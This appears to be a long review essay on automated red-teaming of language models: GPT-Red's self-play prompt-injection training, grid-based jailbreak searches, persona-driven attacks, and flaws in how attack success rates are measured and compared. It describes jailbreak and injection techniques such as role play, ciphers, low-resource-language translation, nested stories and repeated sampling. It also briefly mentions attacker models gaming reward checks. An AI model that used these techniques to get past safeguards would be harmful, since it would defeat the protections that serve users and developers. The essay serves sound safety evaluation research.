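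GPT-Red is trained through self-play, in which attacker and target models learn by competing with each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a target model, such as searching documents or repairing code. The training program selects a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target through a query tool, and revises it based on the response before submitting a final version, which is the only one that counts.

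The program then checks that the attack is valid, inserts it, and lets the target continue its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the target earns one for resisting and completing its original task. Both learn from the outcome. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find others. Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red against many target models because attackers trained against a single one tended to use only a narrow class of attacks.

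A model that may write anything needs these validity checks, since it could otherwise earn rewards by cheating. GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. For jailbreaks, the program also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form. In the purple test, this would exclude a request to translate the word "purple" into French. The checks are not perfect, and Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions, where the target could violate the literal wording of a rule while giving a reasonable answer.

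Query access helped even an untrained attacker model. When Wallace and colleagues limited the number of queries to the target, refining one attack over successive queries achieved more goals than making independent attempts. Hu and colleagues instead limited use of the attacker model and screened its prompts on smaller models first. Their independently written prompts achieved 92.0% of the goals on Claude 3.5, while two older refinement methods achieved 28.0% and 37.5%. The two results are compatible because the teams set different limits. The limit on target queries is the one that matters if the target is expensive or notices repeated attempts.

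### GPT-Red against human red teamers

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is placed in material that the target reads while working. They removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 write new ones against GPT-5.1. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human competitors. It did considerably better when it could query the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the humans.

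GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, so its training must have added something beyond access to the target. The comparison with human attacks had no such control, so some of GPT-Red's lead over them may come from the chance to test and revise. The researchers caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals, so the comparison is good evidence that free-form generation can achieve a known goal, but no evidence that it can find scenarios or goals that nobody has listed.

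Two smaller tests support this. On ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red went on to solve some harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-managed vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three assigned goals, including lowering a price and cancelling another customer's order. The vending machine test was more realistic than a benchmark, but it covered only one system, and people again chose the goals.

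The company that reported these results built both GPT-Red and the targets, and it uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, so few outsiders could repeat it. The training also included less practice on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and attacks over several messages, so GPT-Red's success at prompt injection doesn't establish that a similar attacker would outperform templates at jailbreaking.

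GPT-Red can write and run code, and Wallace and colleagues mention that it can use code to fill in templates, repeat strings or combine several strategies in one attack. An attacker model that is free to write anything may still use a template when that is the most efficient choice. The term "free-form" describes what the model is allowed to write, so a tester still has to examine the prompts to find out what it wrote.

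## The case for guided search from seeds and strategies

Advocates of guided search name the kinds of attack in advance instead of sorting free-form prompts afterwards. Like supporters of free-form generation, they think a language model should choose the wording of each prompt. But they also want a record of what the search has covered, so that it can try what it has missed.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) criticises automated methods for either sticking to one strategy or losing variety as they optimise for success. Its alternative is quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from each other instead of a single best one.

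### How Rainbow Teaming fills a grid

Rainbow Teaming stores prompts in a grid. Samvelyan and colleagues used ten risk categories, which are broad classes of goals such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, which are strategies such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds at most one prompt. A language model writes the first prompts from scratch, or the tester loads them from an existing dataset. After that, the program alters prompts already in the grid.

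Suppose a target model must not name purple or orange, and the tester has listed two strategies, role play and a false claim of need. After a few rounds the grid might look like this:

| | Role play | Claim of need |
|---|---|---|
| **Purple** | A painter describes a canvas; the target says "purple" | A patient mentions an eye test; the target refuses |
| **Orange** | Empty | A shopper is ordering paint; the target says "between red and yellow" |

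For each update, the program picks a stored prompt at random, such as the one about the painter, and a cell to improve, such as the one for orange and claim of need. It favours cells where attacks have done badly. An attacker model then rewrites the prompt once for each dimension of the grid. The first rewrite puts a jar of marmalade on the canvas, and the second turns the painter into a customer who must name the jam's colour to get a refund. The program discards results that share too much wording with the original prompt. This one differs enough, so the program sends it to the target, which answers "orange".

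A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the shopper prompt and decides which is less safe. It picks the answer to the customer prompt, so the program puts that prompt in the cell and deletes the shopper prompt. The painter prompt stays where it was. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because language models agree better with people when the models compare two answers. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the program can't recognise a better prompt.

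Choosing the cell before writing the prompt stops the attacker model from neglecting whole categories. It also means that the program never checks whether the prompt fits its label. If the attacker model had ignored its instructions and written another role play, the program would still have filed it under "claim of need". Llama Guard, one of the two judges used for the final results, did check the risk category, counting an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned category. Neither judge checked the attack style, so ten full columns don't prove that the search found ten strategies.

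### What the search found

Starting from stored prompts is useful if an attack that works for one goal needs only small changes to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues call such prompts stepping stones, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the argument. Samvelyan and colleagues tested it by running the program without reusing stored prompts, and again with each prompt's descendants confined to its own cell. Both versions had lower success rates than the full method.

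After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates cover only the prompts that survived the search. In a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4's labels matched human labels 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judge in a separate cybersecurity experiment was less reliable. It counted every stored prompt as a success, while a human evaluation found that 80% to 94% succeeded, depending on the target.

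If small changes can move an attack from one risk category to another, though, a full column may contain the same attack ten times. Samvelyan and colleagues saw this happen when they switched off the filter that discards near-copies. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the program began reusing its most effective prompts in several cells. The grid was just as full as before, so the filter, not the grid, had kept the wording varied.

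The search did much worse with specific goals. Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 prompts at the 100 forbidden behaviours in JailbreakBench. The benchmark's own classifier counted eight successes, covering seven behaviours, while Llama Guard counted 66, covering 41. PAIR, the older refinement method, did worse with the same attacker model, covering one behaviour according to the benchmark's classifier and 11 according to Llama Guard. But both of Rainbow Teaming's results are far below 92%. When the goal is a whole risk category, the search can keep whichever request the target answers most readily. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a particular behaviour.

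A full grid is also specific to the model it was built on. Prompts found on Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 7B only 1% of the time, whereas those found on Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time. A tester who wants to run one set of prompts on several models should therefore build the set on the most resistant one.

### Keeping more than one prompt per cell

When each cell has only one place, a successful attack can push out another that works differently. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, removed this limit. Their program makes 20 altered versions of a prompt in each round, and a judge model estimates the probability that the target's answer to each version is unsafe. Every version x with a probability above 0.6 joins the cell:

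new contents = old contents ∪ {x : score(x) > 0.6}

In the colour example, the customer who wants a refund could fall in the same cell as a teacher who needs the word for a lesson. The program would never have stored the customer, because the target didn't name the colour.

After 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, the grid held an average of 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt in each of its 100 cells, so most of this hundredfold difference comes from storing more of what the search produces. The larger grid holds about 104 prompts for each combination of risk and style, and many could be paraphrases, because the published algorithm compares a new prompt only with its parent and not with the other prompts in its cell. Dang and colleagues measured diversity only after reducing the grid to one prompt per cell, because the full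 calculation required too much computation.

The success rates are better evidence for the method. With one set of seeds, 54.4% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts succeeded against Ministral 8B. For RainbowPlus the share was 95.6% when Dang and colleagues took the highest-scoring prompt from each cell, and 91.7% when they took the one with the median score. The median is the fairer comparison because it removes the advantage of picking the best of a hundred prompts, and RainbowPlus still leads by about 37 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from prompts that exploit mistakes common to two judges, since RainbowPlus selects prompts with a small version of Llama Guard and a larger version decides the final success rate.

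Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on the 400 requests in HarmBench, this time measuring the share of requests for which at least one prompt worked. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% over twelve models, against 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest rival. It averaged 93.8% on the ten small open models, but reached 29.0% on GPT-4o Mini and only 6.0% on GPT-4.1 Nano, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%. RainbowPlus ran for just one round per request in this test, so it had less chance to build on earlier successes. Even so, its high rates on small open models were a poor guide to its performance on better-defended ones.

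### Training attackers for parts of the grid

Both Rainbow methods produce a set of prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, instead train attacker models, which can keep generating new prompts after the search ends. They argue that a single attacker tends to leave parts of the grid empty, so they train several small ones and divide the attack styles among them.

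In each training step, an attacker receives a risk category c and one of its styles s, and writes a prompt x. The target gives an answer y, and judge models supply the three parts of the reward:

reward = p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

Here p(c | x, y) is the probability that the answer falls into the requested category, p(s | x) is the probability that the prompt uses the requested style, and r(x, y) is the probability that the answer is unsafe. Suppose an attacker assigned to role play writes a claim of need instead, and the three values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is about 0.08, whereas a role play with a style value of 0.9 and the same other values would have received about 0.73. The program periodically checks what each attacker writes and reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most.

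This corrects the labelling problem in Rainbow Teaming by having a judge check whether each prompt uses its assigned style. Against three open models, the attackers filled 97% to 99% of the cells. GFlowNets, an existing training method meant to keep prompts varied, filled 75% to 81%. A filled cell may not contain a successful attack, so Wang and colleagues also added up the unsafe scores across the grid. On that measure, their attackers led by 14% to 33%.

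However, Wang and colleagues had rewarded only their own attackers for filling this grid. The result is good evidence that training can steer attackers towards named strategies, but it can't establish that their prompts would be more varied under a different classification. The result also depends on the style judge, which in these tests was GPT-4.1. The researchers regret that nobody outside OpenAI can examine how such a model reaches its verdicts.

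### Strategies from users and personas

All three methods use a list of styles that researchers wrote. WildTeaming, a 2024 method, instead mines real users' conversations with chatbots for the ways they tried to get around the safeguards, then combines several of these strategies into new attacks. The list can include tricks that no researcher would have thought of, but it is limited to those that users have already tried.

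Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Persona Teaming* that automated methods ignore who the attacker is, although a person's background affects which attacks they think of. They added a step to RainbowPlus in which the attacker model rewrites a prompt as a particular person might phrase it. Persona Teaming starts from the requests in HarmBench, whereas AutoRed, which also uses personas, starts without a list of requests.

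The researchers wrote four personas: two experts in manipulation, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In another version, a language model invents a persona to suit each prompt, and a judge scores the fit. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as high. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, extended the tests from GPT-4o to six models. The success rates below are shares of all attempted prompts:

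| Method | GPT-4o | Average of six targets |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 15.3% |
| With political strategist | 18% | 21.0% |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
| With generated red-teamer personas | 23% | 22.3% |
| With generated ordinary-user personas | 15% | 16.0% |

Expert personas clearly helped, while ordinary-user personas made little difference. The historical revisionist persona raised the success rate by 17 points on GPT-4o, but by only three on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six-model average includes the earlier GPT-4o results, so it isn't an independent check on them. GPT-4o also wrote and judged the prompts throughout.

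In the later paper, Deng and colleagues argue that a persona is more than another category in a grid. A grid lists its categories in advance, whereas a persona is a short description from which the attacker model works out a tone, a motive and a situation. The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, is weak evidence for this. It moved requests into earlier periods, but RainbowPlus already had a style for historical scenarios, and "historical" was among the words most typical of RainbowPlus's successful prompts without any persona. The revisionist may have succeeded largely by applying one effective style to every prompt. The generated red-teamers are better evidence, because the program created 200 of them for GPT-4o and the success rate still doubled.

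The grid was still useful alongside generated personas. When Deng and colleagues removed it, the average success rate fell from 22.3% to 19.0% with red-teamer personas and from 16.0% to 14.2% with ordinary-user personas. Qwen 2.5 72B was an exception: removing the grid raised the rate with ordinary-user personas from 11% to 21%, but the prompts hardly departed from their seeds and closely resembled each other. As with Rainbow Teaming's filter, a tester who looked only at the success rate would have removed the component that kept the attacks varied.

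Human testers also seem to benefit from both. Deng and colleagues had 11 practitioners write attacks by hand, then with the grid's categories, and finally with personas of their own. Several took ideas from the categories, and one wished they had been available from the start. The participants found the persona-based prompts more natural, although one thought most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group. Everyone did the three exercises in the same order, so practice may explain some of the success with personas.

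### What a grid can and cannot count

The main objection to guided search is that a grid ensures variety only along the axes its designers chose. Samvelyan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both list fixed, hand-picked axes among the limitations of their methods. Suppose the target names any forbidden colour when someone asks about the weather on an invented planet. The two-by-two grid has no column for this trick. The attacker model might find it by chance while trying to write a role play, but the program would then file it under role play, and a later prompt could replace it. The tester would see a full grid whether or not the search had ever found the trick.

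A poorly chosen axis can also make a set of attacks look more varied than it is. In their cybersecurity experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues divided one axis of the grid into ten ranges of prompt length, so a single trick written at ten different lengths could fill a whole row.

Supporters can reply that named axes at least make coverage countable. The tester can see from the empty cell for orange and role play what to try next. Perez and colleagues' half a million free-form questions came with no such record, so the researchers had to analyse them afterwards to find out what they had covered. A critic who discovers the planet trick can add a column and rerun the search, whereas a general claim that a set of prompts is varied is much harder to correct. Some advocates of free-form generation have in effect accepted this point, since Hu and colleagues' coverage measure is a grid with a single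 axis, the list of policies.

The reply works better for goals than for strategies. A company can take its risk categories from its own policies, but it has no agreed list of strategies. As with Hu and colleagues' measure, an empty or unsuccessful cell may mean either a resistant target or a weak attacker model. Rainbow Teaming reached a 92% success rate on Llama 3 8B with a 70-billion-parameter model rewriting the prompts. When Dang and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with a 3-billion-parameter attacker, it reached between 36% and 47%. The two tests also differed in their judges and number of rounds, so the attacker's size may explain only part of the gap.

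## Whether reported success rates can be compared

Supporters of all three approaches rely on success rates, usually comparing their own method's rate with a rival's lower one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons often can't establish which attack is better or which model is safer. A published rate estimates the probability that attacks of a certain kind, aimed at a certain range of goals under certain conditions, will succeed. Two rates may estimate different probabilities, and then even perfect measurement wouldn't make them comparable. They may also be poor estimates of the same probability.

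The first problem is that reported success rates may measure different things. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Enrolling more patients would make each rate more precise but would not make the two comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues expect no reasonable medical study to make this mistake, but they find the same kind of mistake in well-known papers on jailbreaking.

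### More attempts give higher rates

Generation Exploitation, a 2023 method, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the target model picks its words. Its developers reported success on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, a method that searches for suffixes to add to the request. They drew one answer per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

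If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The success rate is higher only because the tester made more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time on average under all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. The original claim that some settings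 make the model more vulnerable therefore came partly from counting the best of many answers.

Simply repeating a request can rival elaborate attacks. When researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each with very random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best attack reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The 83% is not a precise benchmark, because the two studies used different judges and very random sampling produces erratic text that a judge may misclassify. But it is good evidence that a paper reporting the best of 50 attempts should also report the success rate from sending each unaltered request 50 times.

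Success rates with the same name can measure different things. In the GPTFuzzer paper, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best template across all questions. Other researchers use it for the share of questions on which at least one attempt works. If ten templates each work on only one of ten questions, and each on a different one, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 100%.

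### AutoRed's lead over older methods

The AutoRed paper contains the main published comparison between free-form prompts and older methods. Diao and colleagues tested their two prompt sets and several rivals on eight models from 2024, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The rivals include ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a task such as completing code; CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request; and GPTFuzzer. The success rates below are shares of prompts. "Flagged" is the share of prompts that the target model identified as risky when asked to assess them instead of answering.

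| Prompts | Success, GPT-4o | Success, Claude 3.5 | Success, DeepSeek | Flagged, GPT-4o | Flagged, Claude 3.5 | Flagged, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 81.83% | 43.54% | 83.78% | 70.24% | 41.64% | 7.80% |
| AutoRed-Medium | 77.67% | 29.19% | 82.36% | 90.44% | 74.08% | 10.38% |
| ReNeLLM | 74.91% | 9.65% | 81.25% | 91.28% | 90.42% | 51.63% |
| CodeChameleon | 11.46% | 3.50% | 86.95% | 98.49% | 98.28% | 93.97% |
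| GPTFuzzer | 5.51% | 0.62% | 32.36% | 99.81% | 100.00% | 78.27% |

The Hard set had the highest success rate on seven of the eight models. Its lead was large on Claude 3.5 and modest on GPT-4o, and it came second to CodeChameleon on DeepSeek. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the seven-point gap on GPT-4o, which is about four times its standard error for sets of 820 and 2,000 prompts. The three-point gap on DeepSeek could be chance. The sets also differ in their goals, in how the researchers selected the prompts, and possibly in how harmful the requests were, so the comparison isn't fair even where the margin of error is small.

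AutoRed's attacker model chooses its own goals, while the older methods start from lists of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving one student a beginner's test and another a graduate exam in a different subject. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the goals, so a higher success rate may only reflect easier goals. CodeChameleon's success rate on Vicuna 7B dropped when it was seeded with AutoRed's prompts, which suggests that goals can matter a great deal, although AutoDAN's rate on that model hardly changed.

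### What filtering does to a success rate

The AutoRed sets contain only prompts that the verifier expected to work. An invented example shows how strongly this can affect a success rate. Suppose an attacker model writes 10,000 prompts, of which 5%, or 500, would succeed. A filter keeps 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, leaving 400 good prompts and 190 bad ones:

400 / (400 + 190) = 68%

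The attacker model still succeeds 5% of the time, but a paper that tests only the filtered set will report 68%.

AutoRed's filter was much more selective. Diao and colleagues generated two million prompts, used 50,000 to train the verifier, and kept 820 of the rest for the Hard set, or about one in 2,400. They published enough data to estimate the success rate without the filter. In one experiment the verifier scored 100,000 prompts, and in another the researchers measured how often prompts with each score worked on GPT-4o. The success rate was 0.6% for a score of 0, which nearly nine tenths of the 100,000 prompts received, and 4.7% for a score of 1. Weighting each rate by the number of prompts with that score gives an overall rate of about 1.7%. AutoRed produced high-scoring prompts at a much higher rate in a third experiment, which would raise the estimate to perhaps 5%. Both estimates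 are far below 82% and no better than GPTFuzzer's 5.5%.

The older methods also involved some selection. For ReNeLLM, Diao and colleagues used an earlier Claude model to filter the prompts and then drew 2,000 at random. They mention no such filter for CodeChameleon or GPTFuzzer, although GPTFuzzer's search discards templates that fail. ReNeLLM also came closest to the newer method's success rate on most of the models.

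Filtering is a legitimate way to build a set of strong prompts. A developer who needs 800 of them doesn't care how many weak ones a program discarded, especially if discarding them required no queries to the model under test. The Hard set's performance on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 is also evidence that the prompts transfer, because neither model belongs to a family used in training the verifier. But the 82% success rate applies to the filtered collection, so we can't use it to judge whether an attacker model that writes freely succeeds more often than one that fills templates. That comparison would require filtering every method's output in the same way or not at all.

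### Disguised requests or milder ones

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all of the older prompts as dangerous, even those that failed as attacks. They often did not flag AutoRed's prompts. Five of the other six models flagged fewer than 20% of AutoRed's Hard set, and DeepSeek flagged an even smaller share. These low rates could mean that AutoRed's prompts disguise harmful requests well or that the requests are milder.

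All eight models flagged the Hard prompts less often than the Medium ones, although the Hard prompts succeeded more often. Both explanations fit this pattern. Filtering for success could have selected the best-disguised harmful prompts. It could equally have selected harmless questions whose answers Llama Guard 2 tends to mark as unsafe, since Diao and colleagues name it as the judge for their whole study. Llama Guard 2 rated only 17.8% of the Hard prompts as unsafe when given them without answers.

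The published examples make the milder reading plausible. In one from the Hard set, a satellite engineer asks which security flaws in common communication protocols people tend to overlook. GPT-4o names missing encryption and weak authentication and recommends fixes, which is material many security courses would cover.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in the study of 17 attacks, which used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of these requests succeeded without any attack. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. The original study had reported success above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. A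 high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety, and the same may be true of part of the AutoRed sets.

### When the judge favours one method

Even with identical goals and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can create a difference that doesn't exist. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is then:

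reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Reported success rates can differ between two models even when the true rates and the judge's accuracy are the same, because the judge can make different kinds of mistakes on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first model, the judge recognizes 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%.

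Such differences can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Rankings of attack methods can also reverse. Attacks that add strings of nonsense, for example, may produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. In the AutoRed study, Llama Guard 2 agreed with people better on AutoRed's prompts than on ReNeLLM's, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.75, but these scores don't show which method benefited.

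One common mistake is to treat every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human ratings. Attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it stopped refusing but gave poor answers. Their StrongREJECT judge asks whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5:

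score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A vague, unconvincing answer rated 1 on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal.

More recent evidence supports this approach. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying language model for the five judges that need one. StrongREJECT's scoring method agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in the other. Only JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, did better, with 92.3% and 95.2%. The developers of JADES built one of the sets and the developers of another tested judge built the other, but JADES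 led on both.

JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. In the second set, people counted 73 of the 330 answers as successes, but only 64.7% of the answers this judge flagged were among those 73. It also missed about 18 of the 73, which partly offset its false alarms, so its overall success rate would have been about 26%, close to the true 22%. A judge can therefore produce a plausible average while being wrong about many individual answers. The errors would not cancel out if one attack mostly triggered false alarms and another mostly produced successes that the judge missed.

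### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and assessed the answers with three judges. The first counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which scores answers following StrongREJECT's instructions, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. All the rates are shares of requests.

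The judges disagreed most about an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across the three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier, and 2.7% according to the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna that a scoring model had rated most promising and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Even with four answers per request to choose from, the third judge found almost no successes, so the 96.0% mostly measured the absence of refusal phrases.

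However, the judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception, which places a request inside a layered science-fiction story, never succeeded under the classifier but succeeded on 37.3% of requests under the StrongREJECT instructions. Persuasive rewordings had the highest success rate under those instructions, 52.7%, but 6.7% under the classifier. The higher rate may partly reflect Qwen3-30B's preferences, because it both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers.

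In a second experiment, the researchers kept the third judge and the target model, Vicuna, but changed how many attempts two attacks received. One attack, DeepInception, uses a fixed template, and the other lets the target model rephrase a request freely over several rounds.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | One answer | Five separate searches of up to five rounds |
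| Success, share of requests | 32% | 64% |
| Revised procedure | Five answers | One search of up to five rounds |
| Success, share of requests | 66% | 16% |

The template method went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead. Either half of this table, published alone, would have seemed to show a clear win for one method. The revised procedure isn't perfectly fair either. Both attacks get at most five answers, but rewriting is also cut from five starting points to one, and it needs extra calls to write and check each version. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of answers.

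The formula for repeated attempts can't correct for such differences afterwards. If every request had the same 32% chance of succeeding with DeepInception, five attempts would succeed on about 85% of requests. The observed rate was 66%, presumably because some requests are much harder than others and extra attempts on those mostly fail. Measuring an attack's success rate with five attempts therefore requires running it five times on each request.

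Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 100 times to Llama 2, using the default level of randomness in Ollama, a popular program for running models. None of the 50 requests had succeeded under any judge with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the success rates were 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers estimated from an informal reading that the true rate was about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to have produced real failures by the model, even without the extreme randomness used in the earlier experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues.

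Picking the best of many answers also multiplies the judge's mistakes, so a judge that is reliable enough for a single answer may be too unreliable for picking the best of 100. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of 100 harmless answers as a success 63% of the time.

The researchers ran no significance tests and didn't repeat the complete experiment. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the gaps of 32 and 50 points are probably not due to the choice of requests. But a second run of the rewriting search might have given quite different results, and nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels in this setting. The study is strong evidence that rankings can reverse, but it only weakly supports any claim about which of the eight attacks is best.

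### One method, many versions

Most attack methods also have settings of their own, and papers often report only the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose two additional measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the relative gap between the best version of an attack and the average one:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

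It is 0 if all versions perform equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one version achieves:

union coverage = goals achieved by any version / all goals

They tried both measures on PAIR, in which an attacker model refines a prompt over several rounds. PAIR comes with three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role play, logic and appeals to authority. Combining each with one, two or three rounds gives nine versions, which the researchers ran on 100 requests from HarmBench:

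| Target model | Best version | Mean of nine | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |

Reporting only the 69% would overstate how well PAIR usually works on Mistral 7B and understate how many goals at least one version of it can achieve. The differences were larger for an attack that teaches the target a cipher. Its best version achieved 81% of the goals on Mistral 7B, while 36 versions averaged 16% and together achieved every goal.

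Maple and colleagues agree that the best version's success rate is worth knowing, but reject the argument that it is the right one to report because a competent attacker would use that version. They point out that an attacker can also try several versions, and that a developer who fixes only the weaknesses exposed by the best one will miss others.

The VSM and union coverage both depend on which versions of an attack the researchers include, which is the problem they are supposed to solve. Much of PAIR's apparent sensitivity comes from differences in the number of rounds. On Mistral 7B, the VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145 when only the three versions with three rounds are included, and their mean success rate is 59%. Union coverage can only rise as researchers add versions, and each version is another attempt. With three rounds, the three sets of instructions achieved 53%, 55% and 69% of the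 goals. If their successes had been independent, they would have covered 93% between them, more than the 88% observed. Running the best version three times might have covered just as many goals, but the researchers didn't include that control, so the experiment can't establish that different instructions are needed to reach different goals.

Union coverage is even harder to interpret for free-form methods. An attacker model that writes each prompt from scratch has no fixed list of versions, so its coverage will keep growing for as long as it runs, and any coverage figure has to be reported with the number of attempts.

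### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether free-form generation beats templates, researchers would have to give both the same goals, which is feasible because OpenAI's GPT-Red and a version of Jailbreak-Zero both accept assigned goals. The developers of each method could tune it on practice goals, and its settings would then stay fixed. Each method would get the same number of queries to the same target models. The researchers would save every prompt and answer and report the share of goals achieved after one, ten and 100 attempts, listing the cost of the attacker model separately. The baseline would be the original requests, sent unaltered the same number of times.

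If one method filters its prompts, the others should have access to the same filter, and the paper should give results with and without it. People who don't know which method produced an answer would label a sample from every combination of method and target. Those labels would supply the judge's error rates for each combination, which allow a correction:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

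Applying this to the example from Chouldechova and colleagues turns the reported 46% and 60% back into 50% for both models. The test would also need more than 500 goals per method, about ten times as many as Nguyen and colleagues used, to reliably detect a difference like that between 82% and 75%. It would need several complete runs as well, to measure how much the searches vary.

Assigning goals would still leave out the main attraction of free-form generation, which is that it may find failures nobody listed. A second test could give every method the same written policy and let it generate its own requests. Raters who don't know which method wrote each request would judge how serious it is, and researchers would compare success rates only among requests of similar seriousness. If AutoRed's prompts kept their lead, disguise would be the better explanation, but if the lead disappeared, the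 models had mostly been answering milder requests.

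## How diversity is measured and which methods score higher

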